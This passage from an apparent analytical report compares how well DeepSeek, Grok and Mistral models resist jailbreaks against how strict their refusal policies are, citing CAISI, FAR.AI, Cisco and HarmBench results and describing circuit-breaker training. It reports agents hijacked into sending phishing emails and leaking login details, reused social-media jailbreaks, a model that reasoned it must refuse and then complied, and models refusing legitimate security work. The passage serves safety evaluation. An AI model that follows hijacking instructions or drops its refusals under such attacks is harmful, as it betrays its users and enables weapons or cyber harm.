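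NIST's announcement doesn't report how often the models answered without a jailbreak, so the break rate can only be bounded. If R1-0528 answered half of the requests directly, the jailbreak broke 88% of its refusals. If it answered 30%, as it did on a different set of harmful prompts in the *FlagEval Findings Report*, the figure is 91%. The break rate would be as low as 50% only if R1-0528 had answered 88% of the requests directly. The American models' break rate can't be above 8%, because under the usual formula it never exceeds the attack success rate. A difference in permissiveness could explain this gap only if R1-0528 refused hardly any openly malicious requests without a jailbreak.

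Filters may account for some of the gap between DeepSeek's 94% and the American models' 8%. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own machines, without the company's filter. Ticong writes that CAISI ran all the models this way, but it can't have done so for GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, whose weights aren't public. OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the four American models, is open-weight, so CAISI could have run it the same way. If the 8% is an average over all four, gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the requests even if the other three answered none, and 32% is still far below 94%.

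CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which somebody hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, some of them sent phishing emails or passed on the user's login details. Hijacking is a different attack from jailbreaking, but it is useful here because no developer wants an agent to act against its own user, so a permissive refusal policy can't explain the result.

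### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

There is some doubt about how much R1 would have refused when asked directly. FAR.AI's May 2026 test of a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, largely avoids this problem. In the *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine sent V4-Pro harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused all of them when asked directly. They then tried three attacks, each of which took at most about two and a half hours of work. The attacks succeeded 100%, 99.6% and 99.6% of the time.

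V4-Pro almost exactly matches the hypothetical Model Q from the discussion of break rates. It refused every request when asked directly, so its attack success rate is also its true break rate. The scoring explanation also fails, because the model refused these requests and DeepSeek's published standards forbid this kind of help.

V4-Pro refused every direct request, then answered nearly all of them when someone tried to get round its refusals. Its policy covered these requests, and it had been trained to apply that policy, but the training rarely held up under attack. A model can therefore have a high attack success rate on a subject without having a permissive policy on it. Of all the DeepSeek tests, this one shows the difference between policy and enforcement most clearly.

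A lower threshold for refusing would probably not have helped much either. Under two of the attacks, V4-Pro refused only 0.4% of harmful requests, and R1 refused 0.6% of FORTRESS's benign prompts. If V4-Pro treats harmless requests roughly as R1 did, a successful attack makes a harmful request look no more suspicious to the model than a harmless one. To refuse half of the attacked requests, it would then have to refuse about half of the harmless ones too. DeepSeek would have to make the model better at recognising attacked requests, or add a safeguard that doesn't rely on the model's own judgement.

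But FAR.AI didn't measure over-refusal, so V4-Pro may still have a high threshold for less blatant requests. Its near-total failure also depends on the choice of attack, since the attacks in the MLCommons benchmark made its responses safer on average. That average covers many known attacks, some of which presumably backfired, while FAR.AI reports three that worked. An attacker needs only one that works, so FAR.AI's result is the better guide to what a determined person could get out of the model.

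The jailbroken answers were also useful, because V4-Pro kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. CAISI's evaluation, published in the same month as FAR.AI's test, put V4-Pro's general capability at about the level of GPT-5. The evaluation covered capability and cost but not jailbreaks.

The attack that worked every time was one that somebody had shared on social media for an earlier model, V3.2. FAR.AI used it unchanged. DeepSeek could have tested V4-Pro against it before release, and training a model to resist one known attack is among the easiest tasks in safety engineering. Now that the model is released, DeepSeek can't fix the copies people have downloaded.

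DeepSeek can still protect its own service, but FAR.AI ran all three attacks through DeepSeek's official interface. The filter that had worked so well in DeepSeek's own tests either wasn't running there or let nearly everything through.

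## Grok, and whether a model that refuses little can resist attack

DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request in FAR.AI's test but complied under attack. xAI, by contrast, decided on principle that Grok should refuse little, and a short list of refusals ought to be easier to defend than a long one. By xAI's own figures, Grok models have almost always refused the requests on that list since August 2025, even under attack, but outside testers have found Grok models among the easiest leading models to break.

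### Why xAI wants few refusals

xAI's main reason is that intent is hard to judge. A model sees little of the context behind a request, and according to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), this often makes it difficult to tell "malignant intent from mere curiosity". xAI therefore told Grok 4 to decline only requests that show clear intent to do something that threatens severe, imminent harm to others. For Grok 4.1 the test became clear intent to break the law. That covers more, since many crimes threaten nobody with severe harm, but a user still has to reveal the intent.

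xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a policy that prohibits help with 12 kinds of serious crime, including child sexual exploitation, terrorism, hacking, making weapons or the most tightly controlled drugs, and attacks on critical infrastructure. Hate speech, political misinformation and adult sexual content are not on the list. Customers who build on the model can tell it not to produce adult content, which implies that it otherwise may.

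Defenders of narrow policies also argue that many refusals don't protect anyone. They say that if anyone can find the same instructions with a web search, withholding them has no effect, and a company isn't negligent for leaving out a precaution that does nothing. xAI made a similar argument about radiological and nuclear weapons in 2025, saying it didn't expect models to help much with these because governments restrict the information and monitor the materials.

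Critics reply that xAI itself doesn't treat all of its refusals as theatre. Grok 4 scored 60% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, on which human experts average 22%, and xAI gave the model's strength in biology as its reason for adding filters. The theatre argument can justify dropping a refusal, but it doesn't excuse the failure of filters that xAI thought necessary. The critics also see such failures as a sign of how the company would handle a more dangerous model.

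### Grok 4 before and after its new instructions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card, the report on abilities and safety that leading developers usually publish with a new model. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, quotes Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, who called this "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

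Outsiders soon published their own tests. The post *xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025) describes tests run on 10 and 11 July. By 15 July xAI had added simple keyword filters, apparently for chemical, biological and self-harm requests, but they stopped none of the methods in the post. SplxAI's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* (2025) reports that, without protective instructions, the model failed most safety benchmarks. After SplxAI strengthened the system prompt with its own tool, the model scored 98%. SplxAI sells that tool, so it had an interest in showing a large improvement.

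xAI published its model card on 20 August. It conceded that earlier generations of Grok had been willing to help with serious crimes and had been easy to hijack. For Grok 4, xAI put its refusal policy in the system prompt, along with a warning about jailbreaks. It then tested the model on harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks. The version for developers answered 0% of the requests directly, 0% with a jailbreak in the user's message and 1% with one in the system prompt. The version on xAI's website answered 0% directly and 1% under attack.

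This comes close to an experiment, because xAI compared the same weights with and without the instructions in the system prompt. It reports that including the policy greatly reduced answers to harmful requests, and that the warning greatly reduced the success of jailbreaks. The warning is the more informative change because it left Grok's narrow policy as it was and added only that users might try to get around it. If the narrow policy had been the main cause of Grok's weakness, the warning shouldn't have helped so much.

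The experiment is incomplete, though. xAI gives no success rates from before the change, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was. xAI had also added input filters, which may account for some of the low rates. All the test requests showed clear criminal intent, the easiest kind to recognise. One critic found that about a week after the card appeared, Grok 4 still answered a plain request for help making a nerve agent, though it refused a week after that.

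A warning might also work by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. xAI says instead that reasoning about the policy made Grok more precise, so that it refused only requests with clear intent to do harm. In signal detection terms, that would be better discrimination. But xAI doesn't report how many harmless requests Grok refused, and Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts mostly move the threshold for refusing. SpeechMap's results for Grok 4 Fast also suggest that the threshold moved. The model answered more requests for contentious speech after xAI revised the system prompt, so the earlier prompt had probably made it refuse requests that xAI wanted it to answer.

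### What xAI reports for later releases

The table gives xAI's figures for text conversations. In the first six rows, "with a jailbreak" means an attack in the user's message. In the last two, it means xAI's standard set of jailbreaks, which also includes attacks spread over several messages.

| Release | Harmful requests answered directly | With a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, developer version (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
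| Grok 4 Fast, with or without reasoning (September 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning (November 2025) | 7% | 2% |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning (November 2025) | 5% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent (April 2026) | 0% | 1% |
| Grok 4.20, several agents (April 2026) | 0% | 2% |
| Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | 0.93% | 0.04% |

Grok 4.1's worse results may not reflect a real decline from Grok 4. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that it had evaluated earlier models only on the English prompts, although it had described the test as covering six languages. Grok 4.1's figures cover all six, and Grok 4 might have done equally badly if it had been tested the same way.

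Grok 4.1 answered fewer harmful requests under attack than without one, so the break rate formula gives about −5% in both modes, although a share of refusals can't be negative. The jailbreaks seem to have turned some answers into refusals, most likely because Grok recognised the attacks. xAI used a fixed collection of jailbreak templates, and a familiar template is a clearer sign of hostile intent than the request inside it.

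The input filter for Grok 4.1 was less reliable under attack, as is usual. It missed 0% of direct requests for restricted chemistry and 12% of those with an attack added. xAI already knew about the attacks used in these tests. A model that refuses because it recognises an attack's template may not refuse when the attack is unfamiliar.

xAI trained Grok 4.20 to reason about the refusal policy before answering. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the model answered 0% of direct requests in the same six languages. The policy's wording had hardly changed since Grok 4.1, so the improvement probably came from the training, although the two models differ in other ways.

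The same release did worse on other tests. On AgentHarm, which gives an AI agent openly malicious tasks without a jailbreak, Grok 4.20 failed to refuse 30% of the time, up from 14% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning. Its hijacking rate rose from 5% to 33%. In xAI's automated audit, which used system prompts that encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated 32% of the time, compared with 16% for Grok 4 and 20% for Grok 4.1.

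xAI attributes the last of these results to Grok 4.20's greater obedience to system prompts. That obedience is a mixed blessing for a company that had fixed Grok 4 by putting rules in the system prompt. A model that follows such instructions more closely enforces xAI's rules better, but it also does more of what a malicious customer writes there. None of this required a change in refusal policy.

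Grok 4.5 launched in July 2026 without a model card or any safety benchmarks, according to Forkast's *SpaceXAI ships Grok 4.5*. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, published later, puts compliance under attack at 0.73%. For Grok 4.6 the figure fell to 0.04%, and attacks carried out over long conversations succeeded 1.0% of the time. Compliance on StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak benchmark, rose from 1.5% to 3.9%, but the company doesn't say how many prompts that test used, so the rise could be chance. The fall from 0.73% to 0.04% was measured on the company's own test set. The company keeps updating that set and patching the failures it finds, so the fall is weaker evidence than the same fall on attacks chosen by someone else would be.

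### Is Grok still permissive?

Whether Grok is permissive depends on the subject. SpeechMap and other tests found that it remains permissive about speech, and Grok 4 answered many of the plain harmful requests on HELM Safety and AIR-Bench. In cybersecurity and biology, Grok can no longer be described as simply permissive or restrictive.

xAI measures cybersecurity with HackerBench, an internal test that mixes ordinary security work with requests that xAI thinks a model should refuse. The table gives xAI's figures, with each company's usual safeguards switched on.

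| Model | Harmful or dual-use requests answered | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.7% | 0.0% |

On this test, Grok is the strictest model with risky requests and refuses no legitimate work. The signal detection formulas can't handle a refusal rate of exactly zero, but if Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol each actually refuse 1% of legitimate requests, Grok's discrimination is about 3.8 and GPT's about 2.7. A model with a narrow refusal policy can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

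There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, xAI chose which requests should count as failures, so its rivals may have lost marks for answers that their own developers permit. This is the scoring problem described earlier, but here it favours Grok. Second, a model can discriminate well on plain requests and still be vulnerable to attack. In FAR.AI's cyber tests, Grok 4.5, which did nearly best on HackerBench, was easy to jailbreak. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did worst on HackerBench, was much harder to break, and had no universal jailbreaks in that domain.

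In biology, Grok now refuses far more than requests with clear criminal intent. On an internal xAI biology test, Grok 4.6 refused 90.7% of the most severe questions, up from 83.3% for Grok 4.5. xAI describes these questions as non-malicious, but the answers could help someone develop a biological weapon. Grok 4.20 was similarly cautious on Applied Scientific's RefusalBench, refusing most dual-use biology requests but few harmless ones.

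Biology is also where Grok has resisted jailbreaks best, but xAI has both widened its refusals and added dedicated filters there, so either change could equally explain the result. Cybersecurity doesn't separate the two explanations either, because Grok refuses hardly any benign requests there and FAR.AI found no sign of a filter blocking requests. Comparing Grok's domains therefore can't show which explanation is right, so the changes xAI made to a single model are more useful.

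Some misuse of Grok needed no jailbreak. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk* reports that SpaceX, xAI's owner, warned investors in its share-sale filing about Grok's deliberately less restrained modes. The filing also disclosed investigations and lawsuits over allegations that people had used Grok to make sexualised images of minors. The 2026 scandal over Grok's image editing involved two separate failures. Where the product allowed users to sexualise pictures of adults with a plain request, the policy was at fault. xAI's rules forbid such images of minors, so if a plain request produced one, the company had failed to enforce its rules. A break rate would count neither case, because neither involved getting past a refusal.

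### Cisco's attacks over several turns

The most detailed outside test of Grok's resistance to persistent attackers comes from Cisco, which published a study of 15 closed models in May 2026. Cisco sent each model 2,006 single-message adversarial prompts. It also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total, about 466 per model, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. It aimed to test the models without added system prompts or content filters.

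| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Without reasoning, Grok was the easiest of the 15 models to break over several turns. Even with reasoning, it was the third easiest. Gemini 3 Pro was easier to break than Grok with reasoning, although Google doesn't advertise Gemini as permissive.

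Nova 2 Lite, a small model from Amazon, had almost the same single-turn rate as Grok without reasoning, but multi-turn attacks succeeded against it less than a tenth as often as against Grok. If a general readiness to answer borderline requests governed both results, the two models' multi-turn rates should also have been similar. However, Cisco's single-turn prompts are themselves attacks, so the 34% isn't a direct compliance rate and can't provide a break rate for either model.

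Turning on reasoning cut Grok's multi-turn rate by about 45 percentage points. The estimates are less certain than they would be with 466 independent attacks, because attacks within one conversation are related and each model had only about 97 conversations. Even if we cautiously treat each conversation as a single observation, the margin of error on the 43% is about ten points, far too small to explain the drop.

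A difference in policy can't explain the gap between the two modes either, assuming that xAI applied the same rules in both. Grok would then be permitted to answer the same requests with or without reasoning, so Cisco's scoring shouldn't produce the gap. The gap is therefore good evidence that resistance can change a great deal while the policy stays the same.

It is less clear what reasoning changed. Cisco sent no benign requests, so Grok may simply have refused more of everything. In SpeechMap's tests, Grok 4.20 complied with far more requests for contentious speech when it reasoned, which suggests that reasoning didn't just make that model more cautious. If Grok 4.1 Fast behaves the same way, reasoning made it better at telling harmful requests from permitted ones.

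xAI's own tests show nothing like this benefit. Grok 4 Fast scored almost the same with and without reasoning, at or near 0% in both modes. Grok 4.1 did worse with reasoning on all five of the malicious-use measures that xAI reports for both modes, including direct requests, jailbreaks and hijacking. The models aren't identical to the one Cisco tested, but the attacks probably matter more. When an attack almost never succeeds, reasoning has hardly any failures to prevent. Over a long conversation, it may help the model notice where a series of innocent-looking messages is heading.

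### Why the two sets of results differ

The most important difference is the choice of attacks. xAI tested Grok 4.1 with fixed templates that fit in one message, whereas Cisco's attackers could respond to a refusal by trying something else. xAI's own documents contain a similar contrast. Grok 4 answered 0% of harmful requests in the refusal test but cooperated with misuse in 19% of cases when an automated auditor built scenarios that put the model under pressure. For Grok 4.1 with reasoning, the rates were 7% and 33%.

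Averages also hide the attacks that matter most. If one of 137 attacks on Grok 4.5 worked on every request and the other 136 never worked, the average success rate would be 0.73%, which is the figure xAI reports. An attacker who tried them in random order would need 69 attempts on average to find the one that works, and could then use it on any request. FAR.AI counted reusable attacks like this, which is how *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* could put the cost of breaking the same model at $58.

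Attacks in Cisco's single-turn test succeeded most often on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice. xAI's list of serious crimes covers none of these, so some of Grok's failures were probably answers that xAI permits.

Under the rescoring formula, Grok's multi-turn rate without reasoning would fall to Gemini's 73% only if xAI permitted what 56% of the attacks asked for and Grok had answered all of those. That share seems too high. With reasoning, Grok would match GPT-5.4 if xAI permitted about 25% and GPT-5.4's rate stayed the same. That is plausible, so scoring may explain much of the difference between those two models.

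The effect of configuration is harder to assess. xAI tests Grok with its production safeguards, and Cisco added none. But when developers use Grok 4 Fast, xAI puts a fixed safety prompt before their own instructions in every conversation. If xAI did the same with Grok 4.1 Fast, Cisco's attacks had to get past that prompt too, and the missing safeguards explain less than they seem to. FAR.AI's result is less ambiguous because it tested Grok 4.5 through xAI's own interface, on weapons and cyber requests that Grok almost always refused when asked directly. Neither the rules nor missing safeguards can explain much of that failure, so the remaining explanation is the attacks themselves.

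Cisco's and FAR.AI's results may not apply to the newest Grok. SpaceXAI's September announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), describes entirely new safeguards and calls the model the strongest the company has tested on refusals and jailbreak resistance. Grok 4.7 let through 3.3% of risky dual-use requests on a newer version of HackerBench, but the announcement gives no success rate for jailbreaks. Its successor, Grok 4.8, was still in training in November. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that xAI had extensively revised the examples used to fine-tune it. Schock's *Grok 4.8* (2026) reports that the company had not announced a release date or any benchmark results as of 6 December.

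## Mistral, and what happens when safeguards are left to the deployer

xAI wrote down what Grok should refuse and tried to enforce it. When Mistral released its first chat model in 2023, it left both jobs to its customers. Its release page called Mistral 7B Instruct a quick demonstration that the underlying model was easy to fine-tune, and stated that it had no moderation mechanism.

This may not have been a considered policy, because Mistral added the statement only after Röttger had publicised some of the model's answers, as 404 Media's *260 Million AI Company Releases Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions on Murder* reports. Mistral also said in the statement that it hoped to work with the community on making the model respect guardrails, which sounds more like unfinished work than a principle. But Mistral's paper on the model already had a section on guardrails, which it treated as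 optional.

### The optional system prompt

In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on public instruction datasets and wrote a short system prompt that deployers could add to make it more careful. With the prompt, the model declined all 175 unsafe requests in their test. If those requests were typical, the true refusal rate was probably above 98%.

Jiang and colleagues don't report how many of the 175 unsafe prompts the model declined without the system prompt, so their test doesn't show how much the system prompt added. It probably added a lot, since the model complied with most of XSTest's unsafe prompts without it. The paper doesn't report any jailbreak attempts against the system prompt either.

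Mistral's prompt lowered its model's score on MT-Bench, which rates answer quality out of ten, from 6.84 to 6.58. Meta's older prompt for Llama 2 lowered it further, to 6.38. The paper's example of excessive caution is a question about how to kill a Linux process. Llama 2 13B refused to answer it under Meta's prompt, while Mistral's model answered correctly under Mistral's. Both models answered it without system prompts.

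Jiang and colleagues also used the chat model as a moderator, asking it to label texts as acceptable or not. Of the texts it accepted, 99.4% were acceptable, and it accepted 95.6% of the acceptable texts. If half of the texts were acceptable, it accepted about 0.6% of the unacceptable ones. In signal detection terms, that is a discrimination of about 4.2, which is very high. The same model that answered most unsafe prompts could recognise unsafe text when asked, but it had not been trained to use this ability when answering prompts.

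### Why leave the policy to the deployer?

Mistral reasons that whoever builds the product knows what it is for and should set its policy. In its documentation's examples, a public chatbot may need to keep its language respectful, while another application may only need to catch personal data. A single policy trained into the model would be too strict for some customers and too lax for others.

Mistral has added more optional safeguards since 2023. Besides the safe-prompt setting and the filters that replaced it, the company launched a moderation service (Mistral, 2024). The service is a classifier that sorts text into nine categories, and Mistral was already using it in its own chat product, Le Chat. Deployers can call the classifier separately and decide what to do with its scores.

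Cybersecurity provides the best argument for this design, because defenders and attackers ask for much the same things. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that OpenAI models breached the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing in July 2026. Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, so they switched to an open model from Z.ai. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that refusals like these make open models essential for cyber defence. He also pointed out that nobody can cut off access to weights that are already public. Attackers who have downloaded the weights therefore keep their access too.

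The filters seem to work reasonably well for those who use them. MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* grades the moderated model "Very Good" on a French benchmark, meaning that it produced fewer than half as many violations as a reference system built from two small open-weight models. The benchmark assumes a user with bad intentions but at most moderate knowledge, so it is a weak guide to jailbreak resistance. MLCommons lists no grade alongside this one for the same model without moderation, so the filter's own contribution is unknown.

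A deployer also has to know that a filter is needed. Microsoft's catalogue entry for the same model, *Mistral Large 24.11*, has fields for safety techniques, safety evaluations and known limitations, but each contains a notice that the provider has not supplied the information.

### HarmBench, with and without attacks

For HarmBench's original results, Mazeika and colleagues tested two early Mistral models, sending each request both directly and under attack. They note that Mistral used no specific safety measures in training these models, which still refused the most egregious requests. Those refusals may have come from examples in the instruction data.

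The table covers the 200 plain requests and the 100 that came with a background document. The attack column gives the most successful attack that Mazeika and colleagues tried on each model, and the last two columns are calculated.

| Model | Type of request | Answered directly | Under the strongest attack | Lift, in points | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Plain | 46.0% | 93.0% | 47.0 | 87% |
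| Mixtral 8x7B | Plain | 40.0% | 88.5% | 48.5 | 81% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Plain | 7.0% | 81.9% | 74.9 | 81% |
| Llama 2 70B | Plain | 0.0% | 36.0% | 36.0 | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | With document | 86.0% | 95.0% | 9.0 | 64% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | With document | 81.0% | 91.9% | 10.9 | 57% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | With document | 20.0% | 64.6% | 44.6 | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | With document | 9.0% | 68.0% | 59.0 | 65% |

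When requests included a document, the best of 15 attacks raised the share that Mistral 7B answered by only nine percentage points over asking directly. Nine of the 15 attacks did worse than asking directly. A 95% attack success rate for this model is therefore almost no evidence of how well jailbreaks work, because the model answered most of these requests without one.

Mistral 7B's refusals on those requests broke at about the same rate as Llama 2's (64% and 65%), but Mistral refused only 14 of the 100 requests, while Llama refused 91. With so few refusals, Mistral's figure could easily be off by 25 points. The comparison between Mixtral and GPT-4 Turbo on plain requests is based on larger numbers. GPT-4 Turbo refused 93% of them directly, and attacks broke its refusals as often as Mixtral's. It faced only seven of the attacks, while Mixtral faced nine, so its refusals may be easier to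 break than the measured rate indicates.

Another comparison uses two chat models built on Mistral 7B: Mistral's own and Zephyr 7B, whose outside developers trained it to be helpful but did not train it to avoid harmful answers. Zephyr answered 83.0% of the plain requests and 97.5% under the strongest attack, for a break rate of 85%. Mistral's own version refused about three times as many requests and had a break rate of 87%. Zephyr's refusals were therefore about as easy to break as those of the less permissive model, although Zephyr presumably refused only the most blatant requests.

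Llama 2's refusals of plain requests broke less than half as often as those of the other three models. Meta had trained it through several rounds of manual attacks, which suggests that engineering made it more resistant, and outside researchers have since trained defences into Mistral 7B as well. But Llama 2 was also notoriously strict, so its readiness to refuse may explain part of the difference.

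### Cisco's test of open-weight models

A later Mistral model did even worse when attackers could continue the conversation. *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a Cisco study (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), tested eight open-weight models with 1,024 single-message attacks each. It also tested them in conversations averaging five to ten turns, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the attacker's messages, adapting them to the replies, and judged the results.

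| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% |

Mistral Large 2 was the easiest to break in both tests, and all five multi-turn strategies worked on it at least 89% of the time. Multi-turn attacks also succeeded more often on it than on any closed model in Cisco's later study, including Grok.

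Chang and colleagues attribute the differences to developers' priorities. Mistral again states in its notes on Large 2 that the model has no moderation mechanisms, and Meta likewise expects developers to tailor safety to their own use. Google and OpenAI emphasize safety more, and their models had the lowest multi-turn rates. This explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from eight models that also differ in size, age and training. Cisco also sells the kind of protection the study recommends.

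Google's Gemma is a particularly weak comparison because the version tested has only a billion parameters, far fewer than Mistral Large 2. A model that small may lose track of a long conversation or give answers too poor to count as harmful. Its single-turn rate was close to Llama's and higher than Qwen's. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is a better example of an open-weight model that resists jailbreaks, because it had a low rate in both tests. That result doesn't depend on a developer's filters, since all eight models are downloadable.

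Cisco didn't measure how many of the requests Mistral Large 2 would answer without an attack, so its break rate depends on what we assume. The attacks broke about 86% of its refusals if it would have answered half of the requests directly, and about 64% if it would have answered 80%.

The scoring is also odd, because Chang and colleagues count a failure when a model violates its "intended safety guardrails or policies", and Mistral had published no such guardrails for Large 2. Cisco in effect supplied them. Anyone who calls this unfair to Mistral also concedes that Mistral hadn't decided what the model should refuse.

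In *From ASR to ASP*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) also found a Mistral model among the most vulnerable of 14 open models. The result adds little because they don't specify which Mistral model it was, and for one of their three attacks they counted a harmless output as a success.

### Newer models refuse more but still break

Mistral's 2026 models refuse many more direct requests than its earlier ones. *Hannibal Mistral*, a small study published that year, tested models on 30 forbidden prompts from StrongREJECT. Ministral 8B, from December 2025, refused 77% of them. Small 4, from March 2026, and Medium 3.5, from May, refused between 93% and 97%, about as many as comparable models from other developers.

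The study then added a simple, unoptimised role-play attack. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, the scores of every Mistral model tested rose to between 0.45 and 0.51, including those of Large 3, the December 2025 flagship. The other developers' models averaged about 0.04, and none exceeded 0.17.

If we treat the harm scores as shares of requests answered, the attack broke about 45% of the refusals of Small 4 and Medium 3.5. For Ministral 8B, which started from a harm score of 0.17, it broke between 34% and 41%. So Mistral roughly closed the gap in direct refusals without making them harder to break. If permissiveness had been the main source of weakness, we would expect some improvement in resistance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed a similar pattern, with almost no resistance to jailbreaks even though it refused every direct request.

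Thirty prompts and one type of attack are limited evidence, since a model may be especially vulnerable to role-play but resist other attacks. The attack also worked on Mistral's own chat service, though it sometimes took a few tries. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had to refuse, then provided the harmful material in its answer. This fits the 2023 finding by Jiang and colleagues that the model was good at recognising unsafe text.

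Large 3 remained very permissive on some subjects and refused almost nothing in Applied Scientific's biology test. Mistral advertises the model's strong adherence to system prompts, which helps deployers who write strict rules but adds no safeguards when they write none.

### Is Mistral still permissive by design?

When Mistral launched the preview of Large 4, which was released in October 2026, it criticised refusals imposed by model providers and promised that organisations could do security work "under their own policies". Mistral reported that Large 4 scored 82% on one test of reproducing and patching real vulnerabilities, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task.

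But the preview did have moderation, since Mistral offered vetted partners and state authorities the same model with less moderation. When Mistral released the weights three weeks later, it described "built-in guardrails" that separate defensive from malicious work. It reports that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests drawn from three public benchmarks, more than any other open model it tested. Kimi K3 refused 94%, GLM-5.3 87%, Gemma 4 31B 84% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51%.

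The figure for DeepSeek is surprising, because V4-Pro refused every direct request in FAR.AI's test. One of Mistral's three benchmarks, AgentHarm, tests models as agents, and V4-Pro may refuse less often in that role. Direct refusal rates depend heavily on the prompts.

Mistral's 96.6% comes from the company's own test and measures coverage of one subject, not resistance to jailbreaks. No independent test of Large 4's jailbreak resistance seems to have been published by early December 2026, and Mistral gave no figures for biology or chemistry with the release.

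Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the European Commission, which lists xAI as having signed the chapter on safety and security. The safety duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Mistral says it used 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips for Large 4. At a plausible 10^15 useful operations per second each, the chips would pass that threshold in about a month, so the duties very likely apply to Large 4.

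According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, companies under these duties must manage four risks by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also write a safety framework and report on their models. Releasing a flagship model with no safeguards, as Mistral did in 2023, would be hard to reconcile with these duties, but companies still have a lot of discretion. A company could meet the duties and still let its model write hate speech, for example.

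"Permissive by design" therefore still fairly describes Mistral's general approach, in which the customer sets most of the policy, but it no longer fits Large 4 on malicious cyber requests, which Mistral wants the model itself to refuse.

### Who an optional safeguard protects

Suppose a bank builds a customer service chatbot on a Mistral model and turns on the filters. A customer who wants something harmful from the chatbot has to get past both the filters and the model. But someone who wants help with a weapon can download the same weights and leave the filters off. That person may not need a jailbreak, and better filters wouldn't affect them.

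The bank could also forget to switch the filters on, or assume that the model came with protection. Turning the filters on by default would prevent that mistake and would barely inconvenience customers with good reasons for turning them off, but it would have no effect on the person with the downloaded copy.

The only obstacle for that person is the refusals trained into the weights, which anyone with the weights can remove by fine-tuning. Those refusals can still raise the effort required. Cisco's attackers succeeded against gpt-oss-20b less than half as often as against Mistral Large 2, with no outside filter on either. A deployer can't add this protection for everyone else, because its changes affect only its own copy of the model.

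## Experiments that change the policy or the safeguards separately

Comparing developers, as Cisco did with Mistral and OpenAI, can't isolate a cause. Some researchers have instead taken a single model, changed one thing about it, and attacked it before and after. Most added a safeguard, and a few changed what the model was supposed to refuse.

If researchers also count the harmless requests the model refuses, they can use the signal detection formulas to roughly estimate whether the change moved the threshold, improved discrimination, or both.

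### Circuit breakers on Mistral 7B

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to make up for the shallowness of ordinary refusal training by disrupting the writing of the harmful answer itself. One of the models they used was a version of Mistral 7B, a good test case because it had so few safeguards of its own.

1. The researchers collect a set of harmful requests and answers, and a separate set of ordinary conversations.
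2. They freeze one copy of the model and train a small add-on to another copy.
3. On harmful text, training penalises the second copy if its internal state points in the same direction as the frozen copy's. The penalty is max(0, cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two states, so it vanishes once they are at right angles.
4. On ordinary conversations, training penalises any distance between the two states, which keeps normal behaviour intact.

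During training, the weight on the harmful-text penalty falls by half, while the weight on the other penalty rises from zero until the two are equal. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU. Afterwards, a model that starts a harmful answer tends to produce gibberish instead of finishing it, however the attacker got it to start.

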